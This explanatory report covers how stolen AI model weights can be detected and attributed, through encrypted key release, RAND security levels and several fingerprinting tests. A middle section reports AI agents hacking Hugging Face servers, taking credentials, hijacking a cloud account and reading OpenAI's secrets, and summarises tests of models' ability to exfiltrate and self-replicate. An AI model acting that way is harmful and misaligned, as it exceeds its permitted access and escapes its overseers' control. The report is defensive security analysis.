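In early 2023 Meta was sharing its Llama model with approved researchers and officials. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that a member of the forum 4chan then uploaded it for anyone to download. Vice calls this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary model. Meta did not deny the leak and sent takedown requests, and at least one online copy disappeared. But 4chan users said they were already running the model on their own machines, and takedown requests can't remove those copies.

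Location played no part in the discovery. Even if Meta had been able to see every copy, location would have been a poor way to identify a stolen one, because approved researchers could be running the model in many places.

People discovered the January 2024 leak of a model from Mistral, a French AI company, in a similar way. A user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, the post said the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Users also noticed the model's unusually high test scores. Some guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized", meaning that someone had stored the model's numbers less precisely so that it could run on weaker computers.

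Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model. The leaked version contained a watermark, but VentureBeat does not report whether the watermark helped Mistral identify the customer. Mensch suggested that the poster "might consider attribution" and did not ask for the post to be taken down. Again, the public recognised the model by its behaviour, not by where it was running.

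The closest thing to a confirmed weight theft in 2026 is a break-in at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. The company discovered the break-in on 6 October (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Its first notice, three days later, mentioned access to internal secrets but no sign of leaked model data (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*).

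On 9 November, Fireworks said the investigation had found that the breach also affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 杨 describes the models as unfinished weights. The public therefore learned that weights were involved more than a month after the break-in was discovered.

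In a separate attack on 24 October, intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider and ran an unauthorised program. 杨 says Fireworks detected this the same day.

None of these reports mentions location as a clue. The early October intruders used Fireworks' internal credentials, so a travel test on those credentials might have raised an alarm, but it would not have shown whether anyone was later running the models elsewhere. The case is also less serious than the theft that worries large developers most, because the models were unfinished and belonged to a small number of customer accounts.

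Not every reported leak from an AI company involves weights. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) describes code offered for sale in September 2026 that looked much like material leaked from Mistral in May. Source code can help a competitor, but it doesn't include the trained model.

Known cases probably make detection look easier than it is. The Llama and Miqu leaks became known because someone published the models. A government or competitor seeking an advantage would have good reason to keep its copy secret, so the public would have no model to recognise.

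### Encrypting the weights and controlling the key

Encryption can bring back the common observer. The developer stores the weights only in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate server, which gives it only to machines that pass attestation. A typical arrangement could work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights file. The key server holds the key, a list of approved software and a register of authorised machines.
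2. A machine that is about to start a replica loads the encrypted file and asks the server for the key.
3. The server sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.
4. The machine creates a temporary pair of keys in protected memory. Its security hardware signs a statement containing the random number, the temporary public key and a description of the software the machine is running.
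5. The server checks the signature, compares the software with the approved list and looks for the machine in the register.
6. If everything matches, the server encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the protected program on that machine can read it. The server records the request.
7. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts the replica. If the machine restarts, it has to ask again.

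A thief who copies only the encrypted file can't use it without the key. Any request for the key goes to the developer's server, which records the time, the machine's identity and its network address. The server could also measure how quickly the machine replies, as in the proposals for locating AI chips.

This makes a travel test possible again, provided that each machine has its own hardware identity. Suppose a machine in Frankfurt requests the key, and ten minutes later a request with the same identity comes from Singapore, about 10,300 km away. The machine would have had to travel at more than 60,000 km/h, so someone has probably copied its signing key. Servers rarely move, so the developer could set the speed limit close to zero, as in a network of fixed sensors, and investigate any unplanned move.

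The server can also count requests. If the autoscaling software starts 600 replicas in a day, the server should release the key 600 times, plus any for restarts and retries. A release that matches none of these would be worth investigating, wherever the requesting machine is.

Counting how many replicas start does not show how many are still running. To track that, the approved software could request permission from the server every hour to keep running, and erase the weights if the server refuses. Running all day, 300 replicas would send 7,200 requests. As with SPIRE's one-hour identities, a long outage could shut down every replica.

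Most of the protection comes from the server's ability to refuse unapproved machines, wherever they are. Location becomes useful mainly when a thief has copied an approved machine's identity, because the thief's request would otherwise appear valid.

### What happens after decryption

AI chips normally compute with decrypted weights, so a running replica has a usable copy in memory. An intruder might extract it through a flaw in the approved software or an attack on the hardware. An insider might add a weight-leaking program to the approved list. Either thief could then run the model elsewhere without asking for the key again.

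Once the thief has decrypted the weights, the copy sends no further requests to the key server, so the developer again has no requests to test. Changing the key protects the remaining encrypted files but doesn't stop the thief from using the decrypted copy, which the developer can't cancel as it could a stolen API key.

If a stolen copy surfaces later, investigators can still use the server's log to narrow their search to the machines that had the decrypted weights at the time of the theft. The log helps only if the developer learns of the theft in some other way.

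### What companies say they use

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer cloud services that can release a key only after a machine has proved which software it is running. Customers could use these services to protect weights, but that doesn't mean a developer uses them for its most valuable models, or that they cover the AI chips as well as the ordinary processors beside them.

OpenAI's *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) called for AI chips with their own cryptographic identities, so that only authorised chips could decrypt a model. It presented this as technology the industry still had to develop.

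Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures the company had introduced, including two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. These measures make theft harder and may reveal an attempt, but they don't make a stolen file unusable.

OpenAI has also encrypted a model to take it out of use. After its AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" an internal research model involved in the attack, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026). Protecting a model that serves customers all day is harder than locking away one that nobody needs to run, because the replicas serving customers need the decrypted weights.

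### RAND's security levels

The best-known scale for protecting weights comes from the research organisation RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make moderate or untargeted efforts |
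| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report co-written by the chief executive of the security company Irregular, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights.

Developers don't normally publish their level, so outsiders have to estimate it. The speaker in *Security*, a 2025 talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, thought most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts them at roughly SL3. If that is right, a determined state could probably still steal the weights.

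Work on the top level has since become more detailed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI developers, data-centre operators and chip suppliers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of detailed requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026.

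One of these requirements is a physical limit on how fast data can leave a "weight enclave", the closed area that holds the weights. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, warn that thieves can compress weights before sending them, so a developer has to base the limit on a smaller file.

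The limit also helps with detection, because staff have more time to notice a transfer that lasts for days. The standard's chapter on *Security Architecture* requires developers to use encrypted physical media for any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the limit, so an alarm for an attempt to send a very large file over the network should rarely be false.

The main measures differ in how much they prevent and how much they reveal:

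| Measure | How it hinders theft | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies and fewer people with access | Leaves fewer ways in | Which account opened the file |
| Limit on outgoing data | Slows the transfer | An unusually large or long transfer |
| Encrypted weights with controlled key release | Makes the encrypted file useless on its own | Key requests from unapproved machines |
| A different mark in each customer's copy | Doesn't stop copying | Whose copy leaked, if it surfaces |

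Only the marks can provide evidence from the stolen copy itself, and someone has to find that copy first. The other measures produce evidence on the developer's own systems, mostly during the theft. A higher RAND level should therefore mean fewer thefts, but it doesn't mean the developer would find a private copy more easily.

### Copies that an AI system starts itself

An AI system could also copy its own weights to another machine. The SL5 standard's *Threat Model* treats this as a form of insider threat. The detection problem is the same as with a human thief, because the test can't detect a copy on a machine that sends no reports, whoever started it.

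A copy that an AI system starts itself may be easier to notice in other ways than one stolen by a state. A state can run stolen weights in its own data centre, but an AI system has no computers or money of its own, so it would have to rent or hijack computers. A cloud provider might notice a new customer renting many AI chips, a payment company might see how the customer pays, and other services might ask for proof of identity when the system opens accounts.

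Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) tested several of these steps in *RepliBench*, a set of evaluations from the UK's AI Security Institute. They divided replication into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, starting a copy on new computers and keeping it running. Twenty groups of tasks tested these steps separately, instead of asking a model to carry out a complete, real escape.

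Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine groups when given the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple security, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

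Those results are weak evidence about the limits of today's models, which are much more capable. It is also hard to estimate the probability of escape from them. Ten attempts is generous if a failed attempt would alert the developer, and a model that can do each step may still fail to do them all in a row. If each of four steps had an independent 80% chance of success, the model would complete all four about 41% of the time.

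Outside such tests, AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They accessed credentials and internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack involved skills that a self-started copy would need, although it is not the same as agents copying their own weights.

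The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets. If such secrets included a decryption key for model weights, an agent that also found the encrypted file could make a working copy. This is a strong reason to release the key only into protected memory on an approved machine instead of storing it where ordinary programs can read it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the intrusion on its own systems largely with AI. The agents' activity left evidence because they were using someone else's servers. A copy running on hijacked machines would leave evidence for the same reason.

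The agents had also gained access to a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal and used it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Someone who hijacks an account avoids the identity check a new customer might face, but the account has a real owner and a spending history, so the tests for stolen accounts apply again.

A copy that needs 16 AI chips at $3 an hour each would add $1,152 a day to a hijacked account's bill. If the account normally spends $200 a day, the total would pass five times the usual daily amount after about 18 hours. If it spends $100,000 a day, the increase would be just over 1%, and the owner might never notice it. A travel test could still catch the login if the copy connected from a distant place while the owner was active, but the alarm would show only that the account had been hijacked. Investigators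 would have to examine the rented machines to learn that a copied model was running on them.

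## How can a stolen model be recognised when someone else serves it?

Once a copy answers other people's requests, the owner can test it by sending secret prompts with planted answers, or by comparing its answers or weights with the original's. A match can be extremely unlikely to be a coincidence, but it doesn't show that anyone stole the model. A skilled thief can also remove most planted marks.

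With most services, the tester can only send prompts and read the answers, but some suspects publish their weights, which the tester can examine directly. Neither kind of test uses time or location, but a match at a service missing from the owner's register is the nearest equivalent of simultaneous presence for a model. All these tests need a suspect, so they can't find a copy that a government or company uses only in private.

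### Secret prompts with planted answers

Before releasing a model, the owner can train it to give a particular answer to a secret prompt. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) used ten prompts of jumbled characters, drawn from sources such as classical Chinese and Japanese Pokémon names. The answer to all ten was the Japanese word for hedgehog. Training a model with 13 billion weights to do this took less than a minute. In tests on 11 models, the models still gave the answer after fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples.

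A service could easily filter out such strange prompts. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, use ordinary English instead:

1. The owner has a language model write the beginning of a sentence.
2. The owner's model ranks every possible next word by probability. The owner sets aside the top words that together make up 80% of the probability.
3. The owner picks one of the next three words at random. It makes sense in the sentence but is an unusual choice.
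4. The owner trains the model to continue the sentence with that word, and limits how far the weights can move so that the model's other abilities don't suffer.
5. To test a suspect, the owner sends the beginning of the sentence and checks the next word.

The researchers planted 24,576 such pairs in a model with 8 billion weights, with little loss of ability. When they planted 8,192 pairs and then fine-tuned the model on other data, more than 60% survived. A large supply is useful because a service may recognise a test prompt and block it afterwards, so the owner should assume each prompt works only once.

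### How strong is a match?

Let q be the probability that an unrelated model gives the planted answer to one prompt. If the answers are independent, the chance that all k prompts match by accident is

q^k

In experiments by Nasery and colleagues, the original model gave the planted answer with an average probability of 1.4% before planting. If q is also 1.4% for an unrelated model, the probability of ten matches out of ten by chance is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹.

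Fine-tuning may erase some answers, so the owner might accept m or more matches out of k. The chance of a false alarm is then

Σ C(k, i) · q^i · (1 − q)^(k − i), for i from m to k

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of k. For at least six matches out of ten, this is about 1.5 in a billion.

But q could be much higher if the suspect model's developer trained the model on similar text. Because the owner picks secretly from three words, an unrelated model has at most a one-in-three chance of matching each prompt. At that rate, six or more matches out of ten would occur by accident about 8% of the time. Using more prompts reduces this risk. With 100 prompts, a bound derived by Nasery and colleagues puts the chance of 60 or more accidental matches below one in a million.

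The hedgehog scheme is weak on independence because all ten prompts have the same answer. If someone published the prompts and another developer's training data included them, that developer's model might match on all ten. A dishonest owner could also query the suspect model first and then claim to have planted its odd answers. Depositing the prompts and answers with a trusted third party before release would prevent this.

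These figures cover false alarms but not misses. According to *Sentient 推出首个开放基准，测试 AI 模型能否证明自身来源* (2026), researchers at the AI company Sentient attacked ten fingerprinting schemes, including their own, and got past nearly all of them while keeping the models useful, so a failed match is only weak evidence that a model wasn't stolen. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) proposes spreading one signature over many natural prompts, so the owner can reconstruct it even if some answers are missing or ambiguous.

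### Comparing the answers

An owner who planted nothing can still compare the suspect's ordinary answers with the original's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test of this kind to check whether companies that offer a published model really run the published weights. The tester sends the same prompts to both models several times and counts the positions at which two answers contain the same word or part of a word. The test statistic is

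D = A + B − 2C

where A is the average overlap between two of the original's answers to the same prompt, B is the same average for the suspect, and C is the average overlap between an answer from each. If the models are the same, D should be close to zero. To find out how large D can get by chance, the tester repeatedly mixes up the two sets of answers and recalculates it.

With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions with a median probability of 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, spending less than $1 on each test, and found that 11 differed from Meta's weights. At that rate, false alarms would explain only one or two of the 11.

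The test is less useful against thieves because it detects differences between models. It would report a stolen copy as different if the thief had compressed or fine-tuned it. In one experiment, the test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples. A low D doesn't prove that a model is a copy, because the test can fail to distinguish closely related models. In a harder version that compared individual characters, it told two sizes of Llama 3.1 apart only 75% of the time.

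Newer methods check which known model the suspect most resembles instead of looking for an exact match. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) tests whether the suspect is closer to the owner's model than to several public models. It found that exact wording becomes unreliable as evidence when a service chooses its words more randomly. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) warns that unrelated models may give the same answers because they learned the same public facts, so matching answers don't prove copying. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same type of statistic as Gao and colleagues to the tools an AI agent chooses, which could help when a service offers an agent instead of a chatbot.

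### Traces of the training order

Models tend to remember the examples they saw late in training better than earlier ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, turn this into a test:

1. The owner picks n training examples at random and notes when the original model saw each one.
2. The owner measures how probable the suspect finds each example.
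3. The owner divides this by the probability from an unrelated model, because some texts are easy for any model to predict.
4. The owner calculates r, the rank correlation between the results and the training order.

Developers usually shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model should show no correlation with the order. The owner checks this by calculating

t = r · √[(n − 2) / (1 − r²)]

The correlation r is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of data. If r is 0.01, 10,000 examples give a t of about 1, which an unrelated model would reach 16% of the time. A million examples give a t of about 10, which an unrelated model would reach less than once in 10²² tests.

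Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models, including some made by averaging the weights of several models. For all but six, the chance of an accidental match was at most about one in 100 million. The tests used 100,000 words or parts of words for one family of models and 5 million for another. Three of the models that gave the weakest results had become much worse at predicting text, so a thief would have escaped detection in those cases only by damaging the model.

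The test still works if the service returns only text, because the owner can estimate the probabilities from its answers. The test needs no planted marks, but the owner must have kept a record of the training order. To convince outsiders, the owner would have to disclose at least part of that record, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

### Comparing the weights

If the suspect's weights are public, investigators can measure how far they are from the original's, but this test can fail badly. *Instructional Fingerprinting* found that Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2, was farther from Llama 2 than three unrelated models were.

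*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares the order of two models' hidden units, the small calculating elements inside each layer. This order is arbitrary and depends on the random numbers that training started from. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. In related models, the first unit tends to pair with the first, the second with the second, and so on, while in unrelated models the order of the pairs is random. A rank correlation measures how closely the pairs follow the original order, and the test combines the results from all layers.

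Among 210 pairs of models with the same design, the test identified all 69 related pairs. These included Llama 2 and Llemma, despite Llemma's further training on 750 billion words or parts of words. A thief could defeat the test by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't change its answers. A second version therefore compares two sets of values that a thief would have to shuffle in the same way. It also works on models with different designs and on models with layers removed, but its error rate has no mathematical guarantee.

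*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a faster tool that samples at most a few hundred megabytes of a model instead of downloading the whole file. The tool found the right parent for all 13 models in the main test and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. In a separate check, a compressed copy of a Mistral model had a similarity of 0.998 to the original, while an unrelated model had 0.003.

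The tool can also analyse merges, in which someone mixes the weights of several models. If x₁, x₂ and so on are samples from the possible parents and y is the sample from the merged model, the tool looks for proportions a₁, a₂ and so on that satisfy

y ≈ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …, with a₁ + a₂ + … = 1

For one merged model with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the method estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It can estimate these proportions only if the tester supplies a list of candidate models that includes the real parents.

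Bin Adil and Aamir's test was too small to show that false alarms are rare enough for a wide search. It produced no errors in 107 pairs, but the actual false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%. At that rate, searching the roughly 2.9 million model collections on Hugging Face for copies of one model could produce about 80,000 false matches. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) also lists chance matches in large registers as an unsolved problem. Some older tests may do worse. *SELF* (2025) reports a very high false-alarm rate for one that compares models' internal responses to the same inputs.

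### Which customer's copy leaked?

A developer who gives the weights to several customers can make each copy give planted answers to a different set of prompts. Nasery and colleagues assign each prompt to a random selection of copies. To identify a leaked copy, the developer tries all the prompts on it and gives each customer one point for every planted answer it returns that was also planted in their copy. The customer with the most points is the likely source.

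Suppose there are 2,048 prompts and each customer's copy has planted answers to a random quarter of them, or 512. If a service runs customer A's copy and all the planted answers survive, A scores 512 and any other customer scores about 128.

Three customers might try to hide the source by running all three of their copies and refusing any prompt on which the copies disagree. But about 2,048 × (1/4)³ = 32 planted prompts would be in all three copies, so the service would still give the planted answers to those prompts. Each of the three customers would score 32, and the chance that a particular innocent customer's copy contained all 32 prompts is (1/4)³², or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

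In the researchers' own simulations with 2,048 marked copies, about 500 prompts per copy were enough to catch at least one of three colluding customers almost every time. Larger groups are harder to catch, but they have to run more models for every request. The researchers have not yet tested colluders who also fine-tune their copies.

A mark identifies which customer's copy leaked, but not who leaked it. Someone may have stolen the copy from the customer, or one of the customer's employees may have leaked it, as happened with Miqu.

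### What else could explain a match?

Several innocent or less serious explanations can produce some of the same results as a theft.

| Explanation | Secret prompts | Weights | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen copy | Match unless the thief removed them | Match | Rule out the other explanations |
| Licensed copy | Match | Match | Contracts, the register and customer marks |
| Reseller that forwards requests | Match | None to compare | The owner's request logs |
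| Common open ancestor | No match if planted after the models split | Match | Compare both models with the ancestor |
| Training on the model's outputs | Usually no match | No match | Similar answers, or a watermark |

No technical test can tell a stolen copy from a licensed one if the files are identical. The owner therefore needs to know who had permission, and a customer may have passed on a copy without breaking the contract.

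A reseller gateway is easier to identify. The owner can send the suspect service a long random sentence and search its own logs for it. If the sentence appears within seconds, the service is forwarding requests to the real model instead of running a copy. If it never appears, the service is more likely to be running a copy, although the reseller might have reworded the request or sent it through a partner cloud whose logs the owner can't search.

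Weight tests in particular can give a false match when two models share an ancestor. Zhu and colleagues found that Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, was related to Meta's Llama 2. Any other model built on Llama 2 would therefore match Miqu, even if its developer had never seen Mistral's file. Prompts that Mistral had planted in its own version would distinguish a copy of Miqu from a model that was only built on Llama 2.

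Training a new model on another model's outputs (distillation) produces similar answers but different weights. Zhu and colleagues count distilled models as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no weight test can detect the connection. Secret prompts are unlikely to work either, because the new model's developer probably never gave them to the original model.

A text watermark can help identify a stolen model. In a common method, the service's software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and slightly favours words from one of them, the "green" list. If the lists are equal in size, 200 words of ordinary text would include about 100 green words. A text with 140 would be very suspicious, because chance alone would produce at least that many only about once in 100 million texts. Nasery and colleagues cite research in which a watermark carried over to a model trained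 on watermarked text.

The software adds this kind of watermark when it chooses each word, so a thief who copies only the weights can run the model without it. Text from a reseller would normally still carry the watermark. If the owner's service always adds one, planted answers without it suggest that the weights were copied. However, a missing watermark isn't proof, because rewriting the text with another model can also remove it.

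### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

A 2025 dispute shows how hard it can be to interpret a match. In July, a group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely the weights vary in four parts of each layer and compared how this spread changes from the first layer to the last.

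The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen was 0.927, while most pairs among the 12 models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Other parts of the two models also looked alike. The accusers found another clue in Huawei's published code, which contained a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team, according to zhangxinyue (2025).

Huawei denied the claim the next day. Its research lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* adds that Huawei said it trained the model from scratch on its own chips, and properly licensed and labelled the open-source code it used. Reusing that code could explain the copyright notice, but it would not explain the similar weights, because a developer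 can reuse code without reusing weights.

The correlation is suspicious, but it has no reliable error rate. Twelve models form only 66 pairs, and some of the models are related. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, so two smooth curves can correlate strongly by chance. Bin Adil and Aamir note that HonestAGI's analysis was taken offline and that no neutral party could rerun the numbers. The second test by Zhu and colleagues would be a better check, because it works on models with different designs and compares thousands of individual units instead of one value per layer.

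A conclusive match would show that Huawei had reused Qwen2.5-14B despite denying it, but not that Huawei had stolen secret weights, because Alibaba had already published the model for anyone to download.

In future, an accused developer that kept a record of its model's random starting values may be able to show that it trained the model from scratch, by comparing the record with traces of those values in the finished weights. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, describes how to recover such traces. The investigation used them to identify the chips on which developers had created their models.
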